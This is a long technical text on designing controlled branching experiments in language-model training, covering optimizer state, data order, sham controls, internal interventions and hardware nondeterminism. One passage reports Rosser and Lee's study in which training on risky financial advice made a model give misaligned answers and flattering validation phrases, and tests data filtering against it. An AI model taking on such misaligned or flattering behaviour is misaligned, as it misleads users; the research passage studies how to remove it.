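Discarding the optimizer's averages sometimes seems to matter little. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) compared keeping and discarding them for a model pretrained on 300 billion tokens, warming up the learning rate again in both cases. The losses differed slightly at first but were similar after another 40 billion tokens. However, β₂ was 0.95, which gives v, the average of squared gradients, a half-life of only about 14 steps. At 0.999, more than a third of v's weighting would still come from old gradients after 1,000 steps. Most forks are also much shorter than 40 billion tokens, so the early difference is more likely to affect their results.

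A third option is to re-estimate the averages without moving the weights. The experimenter computes gradients on a few thousand batches from the original data mixture and updates m and v after each batch. The bias-correction counter should equal the number of batches used, while the schedule counter keeps its old value. This can give a reasonable estimate of v, which mainly reflects the typical size of the gradients, but it can't recover the original m, which depended on the last few dozen batches and the weights at each of those steps.

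A normal loss at restart is a poor test of whether training will turn out the same. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) multiplied some of a language model's weight matrices by a constant and divided the matrices paired with them by the same constant, which in principle leaves the model's predictions unchanged. In a model with 124 million parameters, the edit barely changed the loss at restart but raised the final perplexity by 3.78. Adam's updates don't scale with the weights, so after the edit they were too small for the enlarged matrices and too large for the reduced ones.

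A better test uses a similar model whose true optimizer state is available:

1. Run the planned fork from the true state.
2. Discard that state, re-estimate it, and run the same fork again with the same data and seeds.
3. For each seed, subtract the first paired difference from the second.
4. Check whether the average discrepancy is small enough to ignore.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend an equivalence test for the last step. The experimenter chooses in advance the largest discrepancy that would not matter, and accepts the re-estimated state only if the whole confidence interval for the discrepancy lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.02, an interval from −0.01 to 0.015 passes, but one from −0.04 to 0.03 fails even though it contains zero, because the discrepancy could still be too large.

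Mitra tried to rebuild part of the lost state by keeping a shrunken copy of the first moment. On average, this reversed about 21% of the perplexity increase caused by frequent short interruptions, but one of the five seeds did worse than with a simple reset, so such comparisons need several seeds. The method didn't help after long interruptions, because the copy had shrunk almost to zero.

If no similar model is available, the experimenter can at least check whether the conclusion depends on the missing state. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combined the weights of two networks and continued training the hybrids with fresh averages, the first network's averages, or the second's. Its main conclusions held in all three cases, which suggests they depend on the weights.

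### When the optimizer is the treatment

When the experimenter wants to study the optimizer itself, the arms should still start from the same state and see the same data, but each treatment needs extra care.

In AdamW, the effect of weight decay at each step depends on ηλ. An experiment on λ, such as Truong's, therefore needs the same learning rate in both arms, and its result may not hold at a point in the schedule where η is much smaller. Changing the learning rate also changes the strength of the decay unless the experimenter adjusts λ to compensate. In the original Adam, weight decay is usually added to the gradient, so changing λ also alters m and v. Those changes are part of the treatment's effect, and the experimenter should not correct for them.

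Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a threshold. If gradients rarely reach the threshold, raising it does almost nothing. Even frequent clipping may have little effect, because multiplying every gradient by the same constant scales m and √v equally and leaves Adam's update nearly unchanged. The experimenter should record how often clipping occurs in each arm before interpreting a null result.

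"Pausing the optimizer" is ambiguous because the weights, the averages, the schedule and the data can each stop or continue. The choice can matter a great deal. Topollai and Choromanska randomly skipped updates to one of the averages, m or v, while training a 60-million-parameter language model. Skipping updates to v gradually worsened the final loss, while skipping those to m was far more destabilizing.

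Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, replayed the training of small language models from saved checkpoints and paused the evolution of the weights or the optimizer. In three tests, the pauses delayed when a model acquired a capability by 1,800, 800 and 1,100 steps. As a negative control, Wang changed the clipping threshold. This did not produce the same delays, which is evidence that they were not a response to just any change in the optimizer's settings.

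A model that misses updates will usually learn later simply because it has trained less. The negative control can't rule out this explanation, because changing the clipping threshold doesn't remove any updates. The delay would show that the optimizer's memory matters only if it exceeded the pause, or if it differed between arms that miss the same number of weight updates but treat the averages differently. Wang's finer experiments come closer to this test by branching from the same state and batch, applying or skipping one update, and separating its effect on the weights from its effect on the averages.

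*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) uses more complete controls. It continues training from eight combinations of weights and optimizer moments, and adds two control runs, one with everything restored and one that tests the copying itself. If either control run differed from ordinary training, the procedure for exchanging states would be faulty.

A brief treatment can keep affecting training after it ends because it changes the optimizer's running averages. Guo (2026), in *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions*, compared two ways of choosing how to weight math and code examples over eight steps. One predicted each choice's effect through all the remaining updates, including changes to the averages, and the other predicted its effect through only the next update. The longer prediction led to lower loss in 10 of 12 small models, although the average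 gain was less than 0.0005. Measurements in a fork should therefore continue after the treatment ends, unless the claim is only about its immediate effect.

The effect of switching to a different optimizer is harder to isolate, because the new one may need state that the old one never stored. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) reports that switching partway through training from AdamW to AdEMAMix, which adds a much slower average of past gradients, improved performance. The reverse switch worsened it, so the new optimizer's advantage does not come only from early training. When a switch also discards the old averages, a sham arm can keep the old optimizer but reset its state. Comparing the new optimizer with this arm separates the effect of the new update rule from the effect of losing the old state.

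Changing the batch size causes a similar mismatch even when the optimizer stays the same. If random variation between examples dominates the gradients, quadrupling the batch size roughly halves their typical size, but √v takes hundreds of steps to adjust when β₂ = 0.999. Until then, the updates are smaller than they would be in a run that had always used the larger batch. The experimenter can run the forks well past this adjustment period, or run each batch size twice, once keeping the averages and once resetting them, to see how much of the effect depends on the old state.

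## Building the comparison arm and fixing the data order

Restoring the training state gives both arms the same starting point. They also need the same data apart from the treatment. This is easy to get wrong because changing a few documents can change how the program arranges all the others. That is why the experimenter in the river example replaced sentences instead of deleting or inserting documents.

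### What else an edit changes

Most language-model training programs join documents end to end, with a separator between them, and cut the stream of tokens into rows of fixed length. This is called packing. The program then shuffles the rows and groups them into batches.

Suppose each row holds 4,096 tokens, and the experimenter inserts a 500-token document near the start of the stream. Every later document moves back 500 tokens, so every later row boundary falls at a different point in the text. A document that used to fit in one row may now be split across two, and the model must predict the second part without the first in context. In many programs, tokens can also attend to earlier documents in the same row, so each document's context changes too.

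Shuffling can make this worse, because adding a single short document can give the treated arm a completely different data order. If the insertion adds one row to a dataset of 1,000,000, the program has to draw a random order for 1,000,001 rows, and that order will usually be unrelated to the old one even with the same seed.

Deleting documents causes the same problems and also changes the amount of data, so the treated arm either trains on fewer tokens or reaches later documents early. It also changes the mix of topics. Documents that mention the river are mostly about geography, so an arm without them trains on less geography overall and might do worse on questions about the town for that reason. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that removing large sets of documents alters word frequencies and the balance of domains, while editing a few tokens may have no effect.

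### Replacing documents in place

Replacing documents avoids most of these side effects, provided that nothing else moves:

1. Tokenize, pack and shuffle the control arm's data once, and save the result as a fixed list of rows in training order.
2. Find the documents to change in that list and count their tokens.
3. For each one, choose a replacement with the same number of tokens, from a similar source, that lacks the content under study and appears nowhere else in the fork's data.
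4. Write the replacement over the original, leaving the separators and all other tokens where they were.
5. Compare the two arms' lists token by token, and confirm that they differ only where intended.

Each replacement document must have the same number of tokens as the original, since texts with the same number of words or characters can differ in tokens. Nadkarni and colleagues found an exact match for over 96% of the documents they replaced. In the remaining cases, the new document was a few tokens too long, so they shifted the rest of that row to the right and cut off the excess at its end, leaving the other rows unchanged.

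The difference between the arms is the effect of the original text minus the effect of its replacement. A replacement about a different river could therefore lower the probability of the right answer by teaching the model a wrong one, so an unrelated document is safer. A document taken from later in the training data will appear a second time if the fork runs that far. Nadkarni and colleagues took their replacements from the next stretch of training data, but measured the models before training reached it.

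The same method works when the treatment adds documents. In the treated arm, the new documents take the place of ordinary documents of equal length that remain in the control arm, and the experimenter accepts that the treated arm won't train on the documents they replace.

Some programs shuffle or augment the data while they train, so there is no fixed list to edit. In that case, the order and augmentation of each example should depend on its identity instead of its position. For example, an image-training program might use the first number in a random sequence to crop the first image, the second number to crop the second image, and so on. If the experimenter drops image 500, image 501 takes its number, and every later image also gets a different crop.

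To prevent this, the program can choose each image's crop using a number computed from the experiment's seed, the image's permanent ID and the count of passes through the data. Image 501 then gets the same crop whether or not image 500 is present. Sorting the images by a second number computed the same way shuffles them, and removing one image leaves the others in the same order. The later images would still move forward by one place, and some would change batches, so a missing image needs a substitute with the same ID.

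Two arms with the same data and seed may still read the examples in different orders. Programs often read data with several parallel workers and shuffle it in a buffer that holds only part of the dataset. *Same model, better performance* (2025), a study of language models for DNA, plots the reading orders that result from different combinations of workers, buffers and shuffling methods. Weak shuffling could matter a lot for such data, since in one dataset 37% of consecutive sequences overlapped. Moving one arm to a machine with more processors might change the number of workers and therefore the order. Logging the ID of every example in every batch makes it easy to check that the orders match.

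### Confounding and generality

Data order can undermine a fork in two ways, which need different remedies.

| Design | What the difference between the arms contains |
|---|---|
| One run per arm, each with its own order | The effect of the treatment plus the effect of the different orders |
| Many runs per arm, each with its own order | The effect of the treatment, with order effects averaging out |
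| One run per arm, both with the same order | The effect of the treatment under that order |
| Several pairs of runs, each pair with its own shared order | The effect of the treatment, averaged over orders |

If each arm has only one run and the arms see the data in different orders, data order is a confounder. If the probability of the correct river falls by 0.11, no analysis of the two runs can show how much of the drop comes from the edit. Giving both arms the same data order removes this confounder.

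Using a single data order limits how far the result generalizes. Suppose the chosen order places most of the river documents in the last hundred steps before the measurement. The control model has had little time to forget them, so the measured effect of the edit may be larger than it would be under most orders. The difference is still a real effect of the edit, but it applies to this pair of runs. A claim about the average effect at this checkpoint requires more forks with other orders.

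Experimenters can overlook this limit if they assume that changing the seed changes everything random. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results for image-text models over three seeds. The seed controlled the initial weights and dropout, but the program never passed it to the data loader, so all three runs used the same batch order. The paper explains this and argues that its standard deviations are a lower bound on the full variation. That is plausible, but only runs with different batch orders could show how much larger the full variation is.

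### How much order alone moves results

In an early measurement, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*) fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, 2,100 times on four classification tasks. They ran every combination of a set of data orders and a set of random initializations of the small output layer. On a task with 2,500 training examples, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points over all runs. Fixing either the order or the initialization reduced this to between 6.6 and 6.7 points. On a task with 67,000 examples, the overall standard deviation was only 0.28 points. Part of the difference between the two tasks is that some runs on the small datasets did little better than guessing.

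Pretraining shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times per condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0072 when only the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs are too few to rank the two sources, but if their effects were independent and additive, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Either source alone seems to produce most of the variation seen when both vary.

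Fixing the data order therefore helps little if something else varies. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied substantially between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the same data in the same order from different initial weights. A fork also fixes the initial weights, so hardware effects are the main thing left that could cause such variation.

It isn't clear whether data order or initialization matters more. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much different domains of text contribute at each stage of training. In models with 160 million parameters, these estimates seemed somewhat more sensitive to data order than to initialization, but the broad pattern held when either changed.

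Sweeney (2026) explains in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* why batch order matters more with Adam than with plain gradient descent. Over a short stretch of plain gradient descent, each batch changes the weights by about the same amount wherever it comes, so reordering the batches has little effect. Halving the learning rate cuts the difference between two orders to about a quarter. Adam's running average spreads the effect of each gradient over the following steps. In a stretch of 16 steps with β₁ = 0.9, the first gradient has had about 81% of its effect by the end, and the last has had only 10%. Two orders of the same batches therefore produce different weights, and halving the learning rate only halves the difference. This especially affects forks with a horizon of a few dozen steps, because the batches just before the measurement have had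 little of their effect.

These differences can be large enough to reverse a close comparison. Sweeney fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 512 steps on two mixtures of math and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30, using 25 data orders for each:

| Learning rate | Mean gap in loss between mixtures | Standard deviation between orders | Comparisons with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
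| 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% |

The last column shows how often a comparison of single runs would disagree with the average over all orders. At the highest learning rate, choosing a mixture by comparing one run of each would be little better than chance. The gaps in loss are tiny, and single-run comparisons would be safer for a treatment with a larger effect.

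The usual error bars on a benchmark score don't include variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a benchmark of 1,000 questions, which has an uncertainty of about 3.4 percentage points from sampling alone. Repeating the training with a different data order and initialization of the added weights changed the score by about twice that much. The project had previously reported smaller differences than this between training recipes.

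How much data order matters also depends on the checkpoint. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned copies of seven pretrained models on a new geometric task, using 14 data orders for each model. Accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 0.066 to 0.098 for one model and from 0.093 to 0.308 for another. An estimate of order noise from one checkpoint may therefore be badly wrong for another.

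A data order that works well with one initialization doesn't seem to work well in general, either. Yang and Park also pretrained a model for every combination of ten initializations and ten data orders. An order's performance with its original initialization had almost no correlation (0.02) with its average performance across the other nine. They ran each combination only once, so run-to-run noise may partly explain the low correlation. Still, the result suggests that an experimenter can't find one representative order and use it for every checkpoint.

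Measuring order noise directly takes many runs, but an experimenter can guess from a single run which outcomes it will affect most. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in data order. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these models were mostly the ones whose scores varied most between successive checkpoints of a single run (R² = 0.86). An experimenter can therefore score the last few checkpoints before the branch point and drop the outcomes that fluctuate most.

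### Rewriting OLMo's training data

Nadkarni and colleagues applied in-place replacement to the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2. They trained the smaller model for 500 steps from each branch point and the larger for 150, keeping the original learning-rate schedule and document order. They trained each arm five times in the experiments on simple facts and three times in those on exam questions.

The simple facts came in 12 kinds, such as a place's location or a person's country of citizenship. Replacing every document in the stretch that mentioned both halves of a fact lowered accuracy on the targeted facts, but the models still learned many of them. As a control, Nadkarni and colleagues also tested the models on all the facts they had not targeted. Accuracy on these barely changed, so the replacements had not simply made the models worse at everything.

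A supplementary experiment tested replacement documents that state the same kind of fact about different names. If a document says that a certain architect is a citizen of Japan, its replacement might say that another person is a citizen of another country. These replacements had about the same effect as unrelated documents, so the models were evidently missing the particular pair of names rather than text about citizenship in general.

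Exam questions rarely come down to a pair of names, so for these Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods to find relevant documents. BM25 scores a document by the keywords it shares with the question and answer, and DPR compares vectors meant to capture their meaning. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents with low-scoring ones. The table gives the mean accuracy on the targeted questions:

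| Model and question set | Original data | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

The column for the original data shows another reason to use a rerun as the control. Nadkarni and colleagues targeted questions that the original run first answered correctly at the end of the stretch, so that run scored 100% on them by definition. Some of those correct answers were luck. For the smaller model on SciQ, a set of science questions, a rerun on the same data repeated only 89.8% of them. Replacing the BM25 documents lowered accuracy by 41.5 points relative to the rerun, a drop that would have appeared as 51.7 points if measured against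 the original run.

The same bias appears in reverse when the treatment is an addition. Nadkarni and colleagues took questions that the original run answered correctly only at the next checkpoint, and moved relevant documents forward from the next stretch. The original run scored 0% on these questions by definition, but a rerun of the smaller model scored 20.4% on SciQ without any added documents. Adding the BM25 documents raised this to 47.1%. For the larger model, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 59.4%.

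These results show that replacing the documents BM25 ranks highest slows the learning of the targeted questions and that adding such documents speeds it up, but they don't show that the models learned the answers by reading them in those documents. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge a sample of the highest-scoring documents. It judged that between 9.8% and 61.3% of them contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and search method. Many of the others only covered a related topic.

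In the SciQ experiments, the replacements made up 10.9% to 21.3% of all documents. Losing that much science text might hurt a model on science questions even if none of it contained the answers. Replacing an equal number of random documents would have helped to separate this effect from the effect of losing the answers, but Nadkarni and colleagues report no such arm. The DPR arm partly serves this purpose. It replaced the same number of documents per question and had a smaller effect in all six comparisons, so the choice of documents mattered as well as their number.

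### Sham arms and matching the dose

When the treatment removes selected documents, the obvious sham arm removes the same number at random. Rosser and Lee used this control in a 2026 Alignment Forum post about whether filtering fine-tuning data can remove unwanted behaviors.

They started from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoint and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, updating only a small set of added weights. They studied seven behaviors, including heavy use of bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they used several methods to rank the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the result with that of removing examples at random.

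Targeted removal generally did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet the model used such phrases just as often without the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for them. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Targeted removal reduced refusals, and they returned when the examples most associated with them were added to a training set of coding problems.

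A null result like this could also mean that the ranking methods don't work, so Rosser and Lee tested them on a case with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too, with 6,000 harmless examples. They then removed half of the mixture in different ways:

| Examples removed | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Rate of misaligned answers |
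|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, a gradient-based method | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Chosen by a classifier on the model's internal activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Chosen by another language model | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The two most accurate methods in the table eliminated all or nearly all of the misaligned answers, so they can find the responsible examples when a distinct group of them exists. Compared only with no removal, EK-FAC seems to prevent about a third of the misaligned answers. But the sham arm, which removes random examples, prevents about a quarter, so choosing examples with EK-FAC gained only 1.8 points.

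Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned the other behaviors before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Training on coding problems alone also produced all of these behaviors except refusal, though some less strongly. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint. As in the earlier example of the encyclopedia and the travel guides, data the model saw before the branch point can hide the effect of removing data after it.

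In one of their results, a treated arm beat the sham for the wrong reason. Removing the examples that the classifier linked to ethical frameworks reduced mentions of such frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the unfinished starting model on every other behavior as well. Control outcomes, like the untargeted facts of Nadkarni and colleagues, can reveal this sort of general failure.

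A single random sham may be unrepresentative. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares methods of selecting training data against random selection, which it repeats with three seeds. The benchmark average had a standard deviation of up to 0.56 percentage points across selections, about the same as across training seeds. If the expected effect is only a point or two, the experimenter should draw several random shams.

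Removing the same number of documents from each arm may still not match the dose, the size of the disturbance each arm receives. If the targeted documents are long, removing them takes away more tokens than removing random ones. Sampling the sham documents from the same range of lengths and the same sources as the targeted documents solves this.

Two texts of equal length can also move the weights by very different amounts. A page of ordinary news may have a low loss and a small gradient, while a page of rare names or garbled text produces a large gradient. If the treated arm gets unusual text and the sham arm gets ordinary text, any difference between them might come from the size of the weight change. The experimenter can prevent this by computing the gradients of many candidate texts at the branch point and choosing sham texts whose gradients are about as large as those of the treatment,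 as Speck and Shepard did with some of their passages. With Adam, matching the size of the resulting update is better, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately.

New information tends to produce large gradients because the model predicts it poorly, and those large gradients may be one reason the model learns it. Comparing the documents with a gradient-matched sham removes that part of the effect and tests whether the content matters beyond it. Comparing them with ordinary text measures their total effect, and the matched sham then helps interpret the result.

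### Intervening on a network's internal parts

Some claims are about a mechanism inside the network, for example that a model needs a certain component to acquire an ability. An experimenter can test this by controlling that component during training in one arm.

Singh and colleagues (2024), in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, did this for induction heads, transformer components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They held chosen activations fixed throughout training and identified three smaller mechanisms whose interaction produces these heads. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied attention heads that track grammatical relations between words. They changed the training objective to encourage or discourage such heads, and found that the heads were necessary for models to develop grammatical abilities.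 But briefly suppressing the heads improved the models, apparently because the heads compete with other useful features.

These interventions have side effects that are hard to avoid. Fixing one component changes the gradients that reach the others, and therefore the optimizer's running averages. Adding a term to the loss pulls the weights away from what the main task requires. Either might slow learning even if the component had no special role, so slower learning in the treated arm than in an undisturbed control is weak evidence about the mechanism.

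Yang and Park used a well-matched sham to deal with this. They suspected that their transformers generalized poorly because the models had formed a distorted internal map of the cities. When they added each city's true coordinates to the model's internal activations throughout training, accuracy on new combinations rose from 0.17 to 0.90. In the sham arm, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so each city still had its own consistent signal but the map was wrong, and accuracy stayed at 0.17. The benefit therefore came from the correct map, not from the extra signal that identified each city.

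In another experiment, they fine-tuned a language model while pulling its activations towards those of a second model that had generalized better. As a control, they pulled the activations towards the model's own earlier values. For one 410-million-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 0.278 on questions that required combining two facts. At one setting, the control gave 0.417, and pulling towards the second model gave 0.562. About half of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from restraining the activations, regardless of which model they were pulled towards.

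This control doesn't quite match the treatment in strength. At the start of fine-tuning, the model's activations equal their earlier values, so the control exerts no pull, while the treatment exerts a strong one. Yang and Park in effect ran a better test in their small transformers by pulling a single poor model towards each of 274 others in turn. The better the other model had generalized under a similar restraint, the better the poor one did afterwards (a correlation of 0.70). The models that had generalized badly serve as sham treatments, since they exert a similar pull without the supposed benefit.

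Truong and colleagues had more difficulty ruling out side effects in their work on grokking. Blending the representations of different examples, to keep them from concentrating in a few directions, delayed generalization by 5,020 steps. But blending might also have changed the overall size of the weights, which other researchers consider important for grokking. Truong's team therefore ran another arm that kept the blending but rescaled the weights to track their size in ordinary training. In the 28 of 30 runs in that arm that generalized, generalization came 8,304 steps later than in ordinary training.

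They conclude that concentration matters more than weight size. The experiment shows that the delay doesn't require a difference in weight size. But rescaling the weights at every step also disturbs training, which might explain part of the longer delay. An arm with rescaling but no blending would show the effect of rescaling alone. A sham control for blending would disturb the representations by the same amount but still let them concentrate.

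Truong and colleagues replaced "causal" in earlier versions of their paper with "interventional" because blending may have had other effects that they did not measure. The distinction is useful for any fork that manipulates an internal mechanism. If the arms are otherwise identical, the experiment shows that blending caused the delay, but attributing the delay to the lack of concentration also requires ruling out blending's other effects.

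## Finding and measuring hidden nondeterminism

Two untreated arms can start from the same training state, train on the same rows in the same order with the same seed, and still end with different weights, usually because of rounding. If both arms run under the same conditions, these differences only add noise to the comparison, but they can bias it if the treated arm runs on different hardware from the control, or a month later on newer software.

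### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision. Near 10⁸, neighboring numbers are therefore 8 apart, and the computer rounds 10⁸ + 1 back to 10⁸. The result of a sum then depends on the order of its terms:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Training consists largely of long sums. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, and the gradient for each weight is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. A GPU splits each sum among many parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results affects the last bits of the total. A single rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes a number by at most about one part in 17 million, but later training steps can amplify the change.

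### What changes the order

Some GPU programs use atomic additions, which let many threads add to the same number in memory without overwriting each other's work. The threads add their results in the order they finish, which varies from run to run. In language models, this happens mainly in the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients for the part of the network that combines information across tokens. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most other operations in a transformer either already have a fixed order or can be given one with little overhead.

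The software may also choose a different kernel, the small GPU program that carries out an operation. Libraries contain several kernels for the same operation, and an autotuner may time them and pick the fastest. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a source of nondeterminism because different kernels add numbers in different orders. If another job slows the GPU during the timing, the two arms might use different kernels and get different results, even though each kernel is deterministic.

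When several GPUs share the work, each computes part of the gradient, and a communication library combines the parts. The library chooses its method based on the size of the message, the number of GPUs and the connections between them. Changing the number of GPUs also changes where the program splits each sum. An arm run on four GPUs and an arm run on eight can therefore give different results, even if each repeats bit for bit when rerun.

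The number of GPUs can affect the order of the data, as can the number of data-loading workers. If a loader passes on whichever batch is ready first, the order can vary even between runs on one machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) keep the order fixed in *OPEN-1B* by using the seed to define one sequence of text windows for the whole run. With R GPUs, window m goes to GPU m mod R. Adding GPUs changes which GPU loads a window, but not which windows make up a batch. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that also keeps batches identical across GPU counts.

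Changing the type of hardware can have larger effects. The same seed gives different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, so two arms can have entirely different dropout masks. Processors also differ in whether they round once or twice when computing a × b + c, and in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero. A new library version can also change the arithmetic, so AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* recommends fixing the software versions, the number of GPUs and the way they divide the work.

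### How much results change

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) showed that changing a single bit of a network's initial weights was enough to produce a very different final network. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang et al., 2022) found that nondeterminism barely affected overall accuracy but had a much larger effect on performance for some parts of the data. A narrow outcome, such as the answers to questions about one river, may therefore be noisier than the average loss suggests.

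Rhyner and colleagues measured how hardware affects the training of an 8-billion-parameter language model in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format. They ran 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs from identical states with identical batches. With standard kernels, the losses differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, but differences at some steps reached 13% and 20%. Each step used only one sequence of 4,096 tokens, so differences at single steps would probably be smaller with ordinary batch sizes.

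They also changed the number of GPUs during a run. For 40 steps, the loss exactly matched that of an uninterrupted single-GPU run. It diverged at the first step after the switch from one GPU to four, and later differed by up to 4.2%. Control runs that stopped and resumed at the same points but stayed on one GPU matched the uninterrupted run exactly, so restarting did not cause the divergence. The low precision probably contributed a lot. In a separate test before any training, moving from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many next-word predictions in the 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

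The differences were smaller in Tran and Dang (2026), *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack*. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with the same PyTorch program on two machines, one with three GPUs and one with two, using slightly different batch sizes. At step 2,000, the losses on held-out text were 3.8525 and 3.8560. Tran and Dang use this gap of 0.0035 as a bound on the effect of how they ran the program, but that bound is too low, because their tables show a gap of 0.0147 at step 750.

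Nondeterminism can also enter when the experimenter measures the outcome. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that language models often give varying answers even when they always choose the most probable next token. The lab traced this mainly to kernels that add in a different order depending on how many requests the server processes together, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 questions using deterministic 16-bit kernels. Processing the questions in batches of four instead of one at a time changed three answers, and splitting the model across four GPUs as well changed seven. Both arms of a fork should therefore answer the same questions in the same batches on the same number of GPUs.

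### What deterministic training costs

Reproducing a run exactly is easiest on the same setup, harder with a different number of GPUs, and usually harder still on a different kind of hardware. The overheads below come from different models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What it keeps identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library | Repeated runs on one setup | 2% more time, as cited by Rhyner and colleagues |
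| Deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a fast attention program | Attention gradients in repeated runs | Up to 37.9% lower throughput in the backward pass of attention |
| Batch-invariant kernels | A request's output, whatever else is in the batch | 1.6 to 2.1 times as long; about 34% overhead in a later version |
| CertiSum | 4-bit training across GPU counts, layouts and two GPU makers | 11.8% to 60.5% more time for larger inputs |
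| OPEN-1B's training system | Training across NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as standard PyTorch |

Fixing the order of addition slows computation when threads have to wait for their turn. Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by rearranging the work, which made the deterministic backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast. NVIDIA offers a summation method that groups numbers by size to give the same total on different GPUs, but it takes 20% to 30% longer for large sums.

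CertiSum makes the order of addition irrelevant. In its 4-bit format, every product in a sum is a whole-number multiple of some common unit. If the absolute values of the products add up to less than 2²⁴ units, every partial sum fits in 24 bits, so nothing is rounded and every order gives the same total. On web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the entries in the matrix products. The program checks this as it runs and uses slower, exact methods where it can't confirm the fast result is exact.

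Most forks only need runs to repeat exactly on one setup, because the experimenter can run both arms on the same kind of machine. Exact repeats are possible even for large models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier language model, as deterministic end to end. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two independent training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves.

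Agreement across hardware is more useful when the experimenter wants to explain something about the original run. The hardware's contribution to that run's noise is usually lost, but Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint of OPEN-1B every 100 steps, with the data and code for replaying any step exactly on other hardware. The original run can serve as the control for a fork without any error from rounding, as long as the treated arm uses the same reproducible operations. Computing time limits how much can be replayed, and Donaghy and colleagues consider it infeasible to replay the whole run on one machine.

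### Noise and confounding

If thread timing varies randomly and affects both arms in the same way, it adds noise to each paired difference. This noise favors neither arm on average, and running more pairs reduces its effect.

Suppose every treated arm runs on new GPUs and every control on old ones. If the new GPUs raise the score by 0.5 points on average, the measured effect will be 0.5 points too high however many pairs the experimenter runs. Making each machine deterministic doesn't remove this bias, because the old and new GPUs can still produce different results. Differences in the order of addition may average out over many checkpoints and seeds, but less precise arithmetic could make one arm consistently worse. With only one pair, the experimenter can't separate either kind of difference from the treatment's effect.

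The same problem arises if the treated arms all run after a software update, or if they use more GPUs because the treatment needs more memory. In the second case, the control can run on the same number of GPUs as the treated arms.

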